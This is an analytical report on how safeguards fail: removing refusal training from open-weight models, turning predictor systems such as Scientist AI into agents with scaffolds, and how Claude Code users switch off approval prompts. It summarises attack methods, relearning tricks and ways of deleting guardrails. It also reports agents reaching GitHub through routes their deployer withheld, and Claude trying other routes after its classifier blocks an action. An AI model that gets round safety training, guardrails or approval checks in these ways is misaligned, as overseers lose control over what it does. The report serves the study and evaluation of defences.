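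Some attacks did reduce the model's capability. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. Capability is measured as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, so 0.255 is close to the score expected from guessing. CTRAP, a defence meant to make capability collapse, was much less successful on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

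VAA on Zephyr was the exception, with harmfulness never exceeding 0.069 at any strength. But the defended model's capability was 0.425 before any attack, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, so the defence itself had removed over a third of the model's measured ability. It is hard to tell how much of the low harmfulness came from resistance and how much from the model being less capable overall.

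The study used one dataset and one training goal, and ran each combination only once, so the results for individual defences could shift if the tests were repeated. It did not test any information-removal defence. The attack also stopped after three passes, and a longer one might have broken VAA on Zephyr too. These limits matter little for the main conclusion, because the attack was very simple and the researchers did not adapt it to any of the defences, whereas a real attacker could.

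Conclusions about TAR, a look-ahead defence, have depended heavily on the choice of test. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced it as the first method robust to the rigorous attacks its developers considered. Zloczower and colleagues report that Qi and others then overturned conclusions about both TAR and RepNoise by changing details such as the random seed, the training schedule or the data. According to Casper and colleagues, research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

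### Attacks without fine-tuning

Defences against fine-tuning may also fail to stop attackers who use other methods. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two such defences, TAR and SEAM, against two well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. One edits the weights directly, and the other is a form of jailbreak.

The direct edit was much more effective. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the success rate against the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. Without either defence, the rate rose from 13% to 85%. SEAM unsurprisingly did little against the direct edit, because it works by penalising harmful training and the edit involves no training.

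These rates favor the attacker because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the edit worked. When they chose a single variant in advance, the rate was still 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR. TAR therefore seems to offer some protection against a casual attempt, but its results are uncertain because, for another set of requests, the paper gives the attack's success rate against TAR under the full search of variants as 33% in one place and 77% in another.

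Kuo and colleagues added the direct edit to the attacks that a model trains against, which reduced attack success rates by 10% to 20%. This extends the look-ahead approach to one more attack, but the defended model still has the knowledge, so an attacker only needs to find a way to get it to answer.

### Removing the knowledge

Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological topics with possible weapons uses out of the pre-training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A simple word search flagged fewer than 10% of documents. One version of the filter removed every flagged document. Another version, for part of the data, ran the flagged documents through a small classifier model and kept those it classified as harmless.

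The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, but no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant text, more than ten times as many as the best defences that O'Brien and colleagues applied after pre-training. One would expect this if an attacker has to teach the model the subject rather than just get it to output what it has already learned.

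The filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, for example from a scientific paper or a web search. Adding a defence that scrambles the model's processing of harmful material helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Filtering training data also suits some dangers better than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from multiple studies that it works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not well for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxicity and the refusal of harmful requests. They also cite a test in which filtering appeared ineffective for gpt-oss, so the results may depend heavily on how a developer does it. Several of these researchers also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, and they are frank about the limits of their own approach.

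Filtering probably can't handle cases like the password script. Testing a login page for weak passwords requires the same knowledge as attacking one, and most of that knowledge is ordinary programming, so a developer that filtered it out would have a poor coding assistant.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether filtering explains the models' resistance to fine-tuning, even for biology. They took the models O'Brien and colleagues had released and made a change that took little compute and left every answer the same, but altered how quickly the model learned. They then fine-tuned the models on biology questions. After 293 steps, the filtered model answered 58.5% of those questions correctly without the change and 69.3% with it, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. The opposite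 change made the unfiltered model slower to learn than the filtered one.

Rosati and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their claim that the earlier result is an artefact of how the weights represent the model. They ran each comparison three times, for 293 steps, whereas the original experiment went up to 10,000. On questions that the models had not trained on, which are a better test of regained knowledge, the filtered model improved from 45.3% to 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. With so few runs, this difference is uncertain. Filtering may slow an attacker down, but probably by less than the original figures suggested.

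Their more general argument is stronger. They show that removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that relearning it will take long, and a tiny example makes the point. Let the input x be either 1 or −1, and let the correct answer equal x. The model's answer is a × b × x, where a and b are its only weights. Take two versions:

- With a = 0 and b = 1, the model always answers 0. One training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and every answer is then correct.
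- With a = 0 and b = 0, the model also always answers 0. The same training step changes nothing, because adjusting either weight alone has no effect on the answer while the other is 0.

The two versions behave identically and reveal equally little about the correct answers, yet the first recovers in a single step and the second never recovers under this attack. An attacker could make the second version recover by moving b slightly away from 0 and training as before. A developer therefore can't establish that a model will resist relearning just by showing that it has none of the relevant knowledge at release.

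### Does durability carry its own tax?

It often does, and the loss of performance can be large. The scores below come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Defence and model | General score without the defence | General score with it | Harmfulness after attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA on Zephyr 7B | 66.4% | 42.5% | Never above 0.07 | Zloczower and colleagues |
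| TAR on Llama 3 8B chat model | About 45% | About 18% | 0.76 at worst, compared with 0.88 undefended | Hossain and colleagues |
| T-Vaccine and CTRL on Llama 3 8B models | 38–46% | 7–9% | 0.70 or more on average | Hossain and colleagues |

TAR lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by about 27 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 of these points to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. T-Vaccine and CTRL offer an even worse trade-off. Models trained with them scored 7–9%, which is no better than guessing on questions with up to ten options, and the attacks still succeeded.

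The other defences that Hossain and colleagues tested did less damage but also gave less protection. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD all ended within 0.04 of the undefended model's average harmfulness on the two chat models compared. Better tuning cut Booster's damage to the Llama 3 chat model from 14 points to 8, but a full-strength attack still produced a harmfulness of at least 0.82.

The tuned version of Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack. Such a defence could be worthwhile for a developer mainly worried about customers who damage safety by accident, but this result does not show that it protects against someone who wants to remove the refusals.

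A defence meant to make safety training last can also make a model less capable, which gives people a new reason to remove the defence. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked the version of Llama 2 protected by Vaccine, its harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and its capability on ordinary tasks rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

Filtering seems to have much smaller drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated skills, and running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. But they did not build their models to compete with the best of that size, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Losing knowledge in the filtered field also makes the model less useful to some legitimate users, such as virologists. And developers have to choose the filter before pre-training begins. If they find at the end that it removed the wrong documents, they may have to retrain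 the model from scratch, which would mean an enormous development tax and a long delay.

### The attacker moves second

The developer's deeper problem is that it has to act first. It chooses a defence and publishes the weights, which it can't change afterwards. The attacker can then examine the weights, pick a method and decide how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues point out that the developer can't win by training for longer, because the attacker can later choose to train for even longer.

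The same problem applies to the choice of method. If C(A, θ) is the cost of removing the safety training from weights θ by method A, the removal price is

r = min C(A, θ), taken over every method A available to the attacker

The developer chooses θ to make this minimum as high as possible, but doesn't know all the methods. A defence that makes eight of nine methods a hundred times more expensive may not raise r at all, because the attacker will use the ninth.

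A developer that keeps its weights private is in a much better position because it can respond after an attack. When OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b because people have their own copies of the weights. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

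Making safety training expensive to remove may not protect much once one person has paid to remove it and shared the result. Suppose a new defence raises the price from $200 to $20,000, and one enthusiast pays it and uploads the altered model. At the average of 15,461 downloads that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found for uncensored models, that is about $1.29 per download, and the people who download it pay none of that. A defence for open weights therefore has to deter the most determined person who would share the altered model.

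A developer can release a model in stages, first giving access to a limited group, then watching for misuse and adjusting the safeguards before publishing the weights. This could catch some mistakes, but if people invent new ways to remove the safeguards after the final release, those methods will work on every copy.

### What would count as durable

Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so durability is a matter of degree. A useful claim about durability would include how much money, skill and time it takes to produce a model that is both harmful and capable, using the easiest known method.

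The number of training steps needed to remove safety training is a poor measure of how difficult removal is. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a student could still afford to undo safety training that withstands 10,000 steps. Collecting suitable training data may be a greater obstacle than computing time, particularly for dangerous science, but they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle it is.

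Testers should keep increasing the attacker's budget well beyond what the defender trained against, and report capability and harmfulness together at each stage. They should run the same attack on an undefended model, since a defence that leaves a model only 0.01 less harmful than the undefended one has achieved almost nothing. The tests should also include direct edits to the weights, and changes like those Rosati and colleagues made, which alter how fast a model learns but not its answers. People who didn't design the defence should run the tests, given how far results have fallen under outside testing.

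Removing a defence then has to take enough effort to matter. For refusals, a sensible comparison is the effort of getting similar help from another open model. If an equally capable undefended model can be downloaded for free, nobody needs to break the defended one, however strong its defence. For knowledge that a developer has filtered out, a natural target is that restoring it should take about as much effort as teaching the subject to a model that never encountered it. A durable defence should also leave performance on ordinary tasks close to that of the undefended version, since a defence that ruins the model is of little use. VAA on Zephyr would fail this last requirement, and the other defences in these tests would fail an earlier one.

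## How a non-agentic system is turned into an agent

Removing a model's refusals usually means changing its weights, but turning a non-agentic system into an agent may not require that, because the system often lacks only a scaffold to run it in a loop. How much work the conversion takes depends on why the system isn't already an agent.

The easiest system to convert is one whose model can already act but whose deployer has withheld some permissions. For example, a coding assistant that a firm has cut off from the internet already runs in an agent loop, and the firm can restore its access by changing the settings.

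Withholding a tool does not always keep an agent away from the service behind it. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a catalogue of tools for GitHub, a site that hosts code. In six of 21 runs, the agent finished the task through ordinary shell commands and never used the catalogue. In four, it sent requests straight to GitHub's web interface. Telling the agents which route to use hardly changed this, but removing the login credentials for the other routes worked better. To keep an agent out of a service, a deployer should therefore withhold the credentials as well as the tool, though anyone who holds those credentials can reverse the decision by giving them to the agent.

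A capable model offered only as a chatbot takes slightly more work to turn into an agent. Someone has to write or download a scaffold and connect it to the model, either through access that the developer sells or through published weights. Two of the scaffolds in the same comparison, pi and Tau, are open source and small enough to read in an afternoon. If the developer offers only a web page, a user can still do the scaffold's job by hand, running each command the model suggests and pasting in the output, though this saves little time and the user sees every step.

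A model trained only to predict is the hardest to turn into an agent. It estimates how likely something is to be true, and its training never rewarded it for completing a task. Someone converting it has to write a scaffold and may also have to retrain the model. The main example is Scientist AI, a design meant to keep agency out of the model from the start of training.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative to the agents that leading companies are building. It would explain and predict events without acting on them. They foresaw it helping human scientists, checking the actions that other AI agents propose, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely.

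*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, is an overview of the system LawZero is developing. It describes agency as a combination of affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. The design limits affordances and goal-directedness but not intelligence. Unfortunately, those two are also the easiest for an outsider to add. A scaffold can supply tools, and a line of code can supply a goal, so a would-be defector mostly lacks intelligence, which the predictor provides.

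*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal account of a system with a predictor, a scaffold and a guardrail. The predictor takes a question with context and returns a probability. The scaffold is ordinary code that selects the questions and controls how the answers are used. The guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer or taking another action would cause harm.

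Before training, the developer rewrites most of the data to attribute each claim to its source. "The fault is in line 40" might become "a programmer wrote on 3 May that the fault is in line 40". The rewritten statement is true even if the programmer was wrong, and the model has to infer whether the fault really is in line 40. This matters for agency because people write to persuade, sell and deceive, and a model that learns to continue their text may pick up those habits. Scientist AI should instead treat the text as evidence about the people who wrote it.

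The predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context and D_n is a fixed dataset of n examples. P_0 is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data, and P_n is what an ideal reasoner would believe after seeing all the data. A real model can only approximate P_n.

Training is supposed to keep the effects of a predictor's forecasts from influencing its reward, a property that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Suppose one version of a predictor puts the chance that a bank will fail at 5% and another puts it at 60%. Publishing the 60% forecast would start a run on the bank, making failure much more likely. A developer that published both forecasts and rewarded the more accurate version could end up rewarding the one that caused the run. Under consequence invariance, the developer scores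 both versions only against a fixed dataset, which their forecasts cannot affect. Consequence invariance also rules out choosing between saved versions of the model by how accurate their published predictions proved.

The predictor can still estimate the effects of its own forecasts. For example, the scaffold can query it for the probability that the bank would fail if the system announced a 60% chance of failure. If several announcements would be self-fulfilling, written rules in the scaffold determine which one the system makes.

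The guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of not answering. It measures both in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a given harm. If answering would raise p from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise from −6.9 to −4.6, an increase of 2.3. The guardrail would withhold the answer if its threshold were 1 but release it if the threshold were 3.

### What the safety guarantee covers

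Even with no reward for influencing the world, training could produce a dangerous predictor by chance. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor as one that would push the risk of a given harm above a set limit even when deployed behind the guardrail. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Among predictors that do equally well in training, some share is dangerous. R is the largest such share at any level of performance, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

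Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose that a harmful plan succeeds only if the guardrail wrongly passes 20 separate steps, each with a probability of 10%. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. But if they all follow from one false belief, such as a wrong idea about how a poison works, the chance could be close to 10%. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and they acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be more common if the errors that matter have little effect on the training score.

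The paper predicts that C will be small because training contains no direct signal about consequences. It suggests checking this by comparing predictors with similar scores to see whether any information available during training, such as the direction of the updates, identifies the dangerous ones. The argument is plausible, but it hasn't yet been tested on a working system. The paper also says what rewriting the training data must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for doing it.

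The paper's abstract states a limit that is more important for defection. The guarantees concern goals that arise inside the predictor, and they "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". They do not cover deliberate misuse, prompts designed to trick the system, or the safety of any agent built on top of it. Somebody could therefore turn the predictor into an agent without violating the guarantee, because that person would supply the goal.

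### From predictions to actions

The argument that a predictor can become an agent has three premises:

1. A good predictor can estimate the result of each possible action.
2. Code can pick the action with the highest rating.
3. Code can carry out that action, record what happened and repeat.

If all three are true, the predictor and a small amount of ordinary software together pursue a goal, even though the predictor's training gave it none. In symbols, the code picks

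a* = argmax Q(g | x, do(a)), taken over every action a in A

Q is the predictor's estimate, g is a statement that the goal has been reached, x is everything known so far, and A is the set of actions under consideration. The notation do(a) means that the system carries out action a, rather than learning that it happened. After each action, the code adds the result to x and chooses again.

For the coding assistant, g might be "all tests pass by 5 p.m." The predictor rates three possible edits at 20%, 70% and 40%, so the code makes the edit rated 70% and runs the tests. One test still fails, so the code adds the error message to x, gets new ratings and tries again, all without any change to the predictor's weights.

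Fornasiere and colleagues contrast a chess engine, which has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier that has no goal and is trained simply to fit its observations. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, objected that one could train a classifier to label chess moves by quality. The classifier becomes a chess player once somebody treats its outputs as moves to play, even though the model hasn't changed.

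All three premises hold here. The classifier can rate every legal move, a few lines of code can play the highest-rated one, and the same code can run the classifier again after the opponent moves.

Suppose the classifier in this example estimates the probability that White wins after each move. Code that picks the move with the highest estimate plays White to win. Changing one line so that it picks the lowest makes it play White to lose, with the same weights. The example therefore doesn't show that the classifier had a preference for winning before the code was added. Bengio and colleagues and the commenter can both be right, because a whole system can have a preference between outcomes even if the predictor inside it has none.

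Chess is also an unusually easy case for the argument. The rules give a complete list of legal moves, often only a few dozen, and everything relevant is on the board. There is no such list of ways to repair a program, so something has to propose the candidate edits in A. An ordinary language model could do this, but a person with a language model that reliably proposes good edits already has most of a coding agent. The predictor only helps them choose better among those edits.

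LawZero proposes to prevent misuse by restricting access. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for a public interface to limit users to factual questions and bar questions about how agents would behave. A second copy of the system would help to filter out forbidden or harmful queries. These measures would block a question such as how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. They would probably not block "if the program contains this edit, will the tests pass?", which is a factual question about code and the only kind of question the loop needs. The harm filter might let through every step of a harmless task and many steps of a harmful one, if each looks innocent by itself.

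The constraints are also part of the interface, so they offer no protection against someone who has the predictor's weights. If the predictor were open-weight, removing the constraints would take roughly as much work as writing a new scaffold. LawZero could keep the weights private, as companies do with many of their strongest models, but the defence would then depend on LawZero's security and decisions.

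### Would the result be any good?

Running a model in a loop makes it an agent by most definitions, but not necessarily a competent one. Reid and colleagues describe a harness and scaffold as "necessary but not sufficient" for a competent agent. They attribute much of current agents' ability to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms that it succeeded, for example by running tests. This training, which a pure predictor would not have had, improves a model's ability to make multi-step plans and use tools.

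Someone with the weights could add this training later, but how much work it would take is uncertain. Teaching a model to plan may be more like teaching it a new subject than like removing its refusals. But Scientist AI's training data would include records of past tool use, from which the predictor could learn what tools tend to return, so it might need less extra training than a model starting from scratch.

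Retraining would also damage the honesty that makes the predictor attractive. Bengio and colleagues say that training it on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure their design is meant to exclude. A firm that did this would have a better agent but could no longer rely on the argument that the model's predictions are disinterested. In the condition for profitable defection, V > r + k + p, retraining raises r, the removal price, and the loss of honesty raises k, the capability lost. The firm could avoid the loss of honesty by training a separate model to propose actions and leaving the predictor unchanged.

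Prediction might also be too slow. If each step offers 20 possible actions, comparing every five-step plan requires 20⁵, or 3.2 million, predictions. At a tenth of a second each, they would take about 89 hours. Rating one step at a time requires only 100 predictions, but each rating has to account for what the system will do afterwards. Running predictions in parallel or considering only a few promising actions would help, but speed is still likely to be a bigger obstacle for long tasks than for short ones.

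Accuracy on ordinary questions also doesn't guarantee good choices. Suppose that 100 possible actions each have a 50% chance of success, and that the predictor's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 75% on average, but the chosen action will succeed only half the time. Code that always picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one the predictor has overestimated, and the overestimate tends to grow as more actions are considered.

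Errors also accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Reid and colleagues consider long-range planning one of the areas where agents struggle most, because nothing shows whether a plan was the best one and early errors affect everything that follows. The loop offers some protection, since the coding assistant can try something else when a test fails. It offers much less when a mistake stays hidden for weeks or can't be reversed.

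These objections suggest that a converted predictor would be much better at short tasks with quick feedback than at running a company. That still matters, because much commercial software work consists of such tasks.

### Having the choice not to build the loop

In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter accepted that scaffolding might turn a predictor into an agent, but thought the situation is importantly different "if you have the choice not to". The commenter placed training methods on a spectrum. At one end is a system trained for years on a company's stock price, with many actions and observations every second. This system would almost certainly become a powerful agent, because training selected it for moving the world in a particular direction. At the other end is a system whose training score depends only on its answers. Today's language models, after reinforcement learning on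 shorter tasks, fall in between.

The distinction between an agent and a predictor matters most when people try to stop the system. An agent that training has selected for results may produce outputs that work around their efforts, because such outputs get results. A truthful predictor gives the same answer whatever its users plan to do with it, leaving aside forecasts that affect their own outcome. Users who dislike the consequences can stop acting on its answers.

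This is a strong reply to the claim that predictors are no safer than agents, but a weaker one to the worry about defection, because whoever would have to refrain from building the loop gains from building it. One firm's restraint also doesn't stop others with access to the same predictor from building the loop, and others can copy a published scaffold as easily as an uncensored model.

People may also make this choice without recognising it. Another comment in the same discussion described someone asking a predictor what code to put into a robot and then installing it. That person has written no loop and may think of the predictor as a reference book, but its answer now controls a machine. The commenter who defended predictors was much less worried by a single plan of this kind than by a loop with continuous feedback, which could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as training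 for long-term results. That seems right if people read the plan before using it, but less so if the plan is thousands of lines of code that they haven't read.

### The reply on competitiveness

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a non-agentic system would lose out commercially, because useful AI has to run experiments, search for information and adapt as it goes. They reply that the whole system can do these things even if the predictor does not. The scaffold or a person would act, following explicit rules that others can audit, and any goals would be in readable code instead of hidden in the weights.

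They allow the system to use a tool only to improve its answer to the current question, and the result may reach the predictor only as information. The tool calls must not train the predictor to steer the world. If a trained component chooses which tools to call, it should be judged by whether predictions improve, not by some effect outside the system. Under these rules, the coding assistant could look up the documentation to predict whether an edit will work, but it could not learn from experience which answers persuade the programmer to accept its edits.

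The reply shows that a system can be active without a predictor that has goals of its own, but not that it would perform as well as an agent trained on results. The paper leaves the design of a Scientist AI agent to later work. Another LessWrong commenter suspected that agency helps a model reach a given level of ability with less computing power. If so, a non-agentic model would need more computing power to reach the same level, which might itself make agency more likely. The commenter thought it might take experiments to find out which effect is larger.

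A non-agentic system is easier to turn into an agent if its scaffold already searches databases, runs simulations and checks actions with a guardrail, because that scaffold contains most of what an agent needs. To convert it, a deployer would replace the goal "improve this prediction" with another, widen the list of tools and delete the guardrail. These are edits to code, like removing the approval step from a coding assistant. A goal written in readable code is easier to inspect than one in a model's weights, but it is also easier to change.

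### How much a scaffold can change

Alier Forment and colleagues ran one software task with seven scaffolds and five language models. The agent had to find an issue in a GitHub project, create a branch (a separate working copy), apply a supplied change, save it, submit it for review and count the files in a folder. They checked the results in the project itself, because an agent can report success without having done the work.

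One of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, has 27 billion weights and can run on a single workstation. It finished the task at least once under each of the seven scaffolds, and in 10 of the 12 tested combinations of scaffold and tools. It read 17,416 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) with Tau. With Codex and the catalogue of GitHub tools, it made 108 tool calls and read 2,418,828 tokens, 139 times as many.

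The factor of 139 compares two single runs and combines the effects of the scaffold and the tool catalogue. Among runs that completed the task with the command line alone, the highest figure was still 17.6 times the lowest. Runs with identical setups typically differed by a factor of about 1.5, and at most 5.4, so chance is unlikely to explain the 17.6-fold gap.

The cheapest scaffolds were also the simplest. The median run with pi cost about one cent, and pi and Tau completed all eight of their runs in the main experiment and 11 of 12 in a later set of repeats. Turning a chatbot into an agent for a routine task therefore doesn't require an elaborate scaffold, and a good scaffold may already be available for free. However, the task was short and its instructions were precise, so the result is only weak evidence about open-ended work.

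On harder problems, the scaffold can affect success as well as cost. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules a system has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with another scaffold, at a cost of $19,000. The standard scaffold lets the model carry forward notes it has selected. The other preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

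The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the better harness with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the better one and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

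An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved in a similar way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

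A developer that tests a restricted system only in its own scaffold could therefore seriously underestimate what others could do with the model. The value of defecting, V, may also rise after release, even if the weights don't change, because someone writes better software.

A new scaffold leaves a model's safety training in place but may change how the model behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds. A loop that alternates between reasoning and acting lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, as did a scaffold with several cooperating agents. A scaffold that divides each question among several model calls lowered it by 7.3 points and often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions.

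The effects varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On a test of whether models flatter their users, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with the question-dividing scaffold, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. The benchmarks also covered bias, truthfulness and unnecessary refusals, none of which shows whether an agent would carry out a harmful task. Gringras sensibly recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold, but a developer can't do this without knowing what scaffolds other people will write.

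None of these experiments used a natively non-agentic model. GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.6-27B were already suited to following instructions and calling tools, and a scaffold that brings out those abilities may do little for a model that never learned them. The results are therefore good evidence about restricted agents and chatbots but only weak evidence about Scientist AI.

Researchers could test this directly by taking a model trained only to predict and giving it the same tasks in three setups: with a scaffold alone, with a separate model proposing actions, and after further training on results. They would compare its performance with that of an agent of similar size, built with a similar amount of computing power. If the scaffold alone closed most of the performance gap, converting a predictor would take little more effort than converting a chatbot. If only further training did, keeping the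 weights private would be a much stronger protection, because an outsider with query access could build the scaffold but not a competent agent.

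## Human approval of each action, and how users switch it off

Claude Code's approval prompts are the best-measured restriction on an agent, because Anthropic has published how often users approve, skip or turn off the prompts. Those figures come from Anthropic or contractors it paid, and Anthropic used most of them to justify dropping approval as the default. Two independent surveys and an experiment provide a partial check on the figures.

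### From asking every time to an automated check

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default as "purposefully conservative". Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction that can do anything from running a test to deleting a folder). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an independent record of deployed agents, lists the same requirements and adds that the agent needed permission to read files outside the folder it started in.

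Users can relax the prompts in several ways:

| What the user chooses | What then runs without asking her |
|---|---|
| "Don't ask again", or a written allow rule | Any command that matches, such as every Python script |
| Accept-edits mode | File edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the working folder |
| A sandbox | Commands confined to an isolated area, with limited access to files and the network |
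| Auto mode | Whatever a classifier model lets through |
| Bypass mode | Almost everything |

Most ways of switching off approval take seconds. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a keyboard shortcut cycles through several modes, and a prompt about a shell command can include an option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode. Bypass mode is a little more deliberate, because the user has to enable it in the settings or at start-up. An administrator can restrict some of these choices for a whole organisation.

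Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the automated check works. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead at once. Edits inside the project folder do too, because the user can review them later through version control, which keeps a history of the code. Most other actions go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the actions Claude requests, but not Claude's explanations, because these might lead it to allow something dangerous.

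The classifier first makes a quick pass that errs towards blocking, then re-examines only the actions it flagged. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two passes together blocked 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

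In auto mode, the coding assistant could have made its one-file fix while the programmer was at lunch, and she could have reviewed it when she returned.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, reported that by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. The previous default is still available as "Manual" mode.

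### Turning the prompts off

Many users had removed the restriction before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% includes both users who never see a prompt and users who once told Claude Code to stop asking about a harmless command. The 25% is a better measure of full removal, but it counts sessions, not users, so heavy users affect it more.

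Allow rules also remove approval, and some users may not realise how much they remove. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written such a rule. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. If those percentages refer to all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had removed most of the protection. If they refer only to people with rules, about 24% of all users had. The share of users with rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

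Experienced users turned off approval prompts more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study of millions of interactions that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experience may not explain all of this difference, because people who reach 750 sessions are heavy users and may have wanted to give Claude Code more autonomy from the start.

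The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible for ordinary mistakes, but interruption is a poor substitute for approval when a command can delete a database in under a second. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%).

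Independent evidence also suggests that people may not replace approval with other precautions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Most used several agents, including Claude Code (79%), GitHub Copilot's agent mode (59%) and OpenAI's Codex (50%). Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. When developers intervened, 65% said it was because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was because the agent was about to run a risky command.

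### Approving without reading

Turning off permission prompts leaves a record in the settings, but approving them without reading is much harder to detect because a careless approval looks the same as a careful one. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. This doesn't prove that users weren't reading them, since a perfect reviewer would approve 98% if only two prompts in 100 deserved rejection.

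Anthropic contrasts the 97% with users' rejection of 39% of Claude's plans for a task. This suggests that people object when they have something substantial to judge. But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the gap doesn't measure inattention to commands either.

Developers' own reports are more direct evidence. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 36% for internet access and connected tools, and 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The careful reviewers may be relying on code review to catch problems, but a command can leak a password without leaving any trace in the code.

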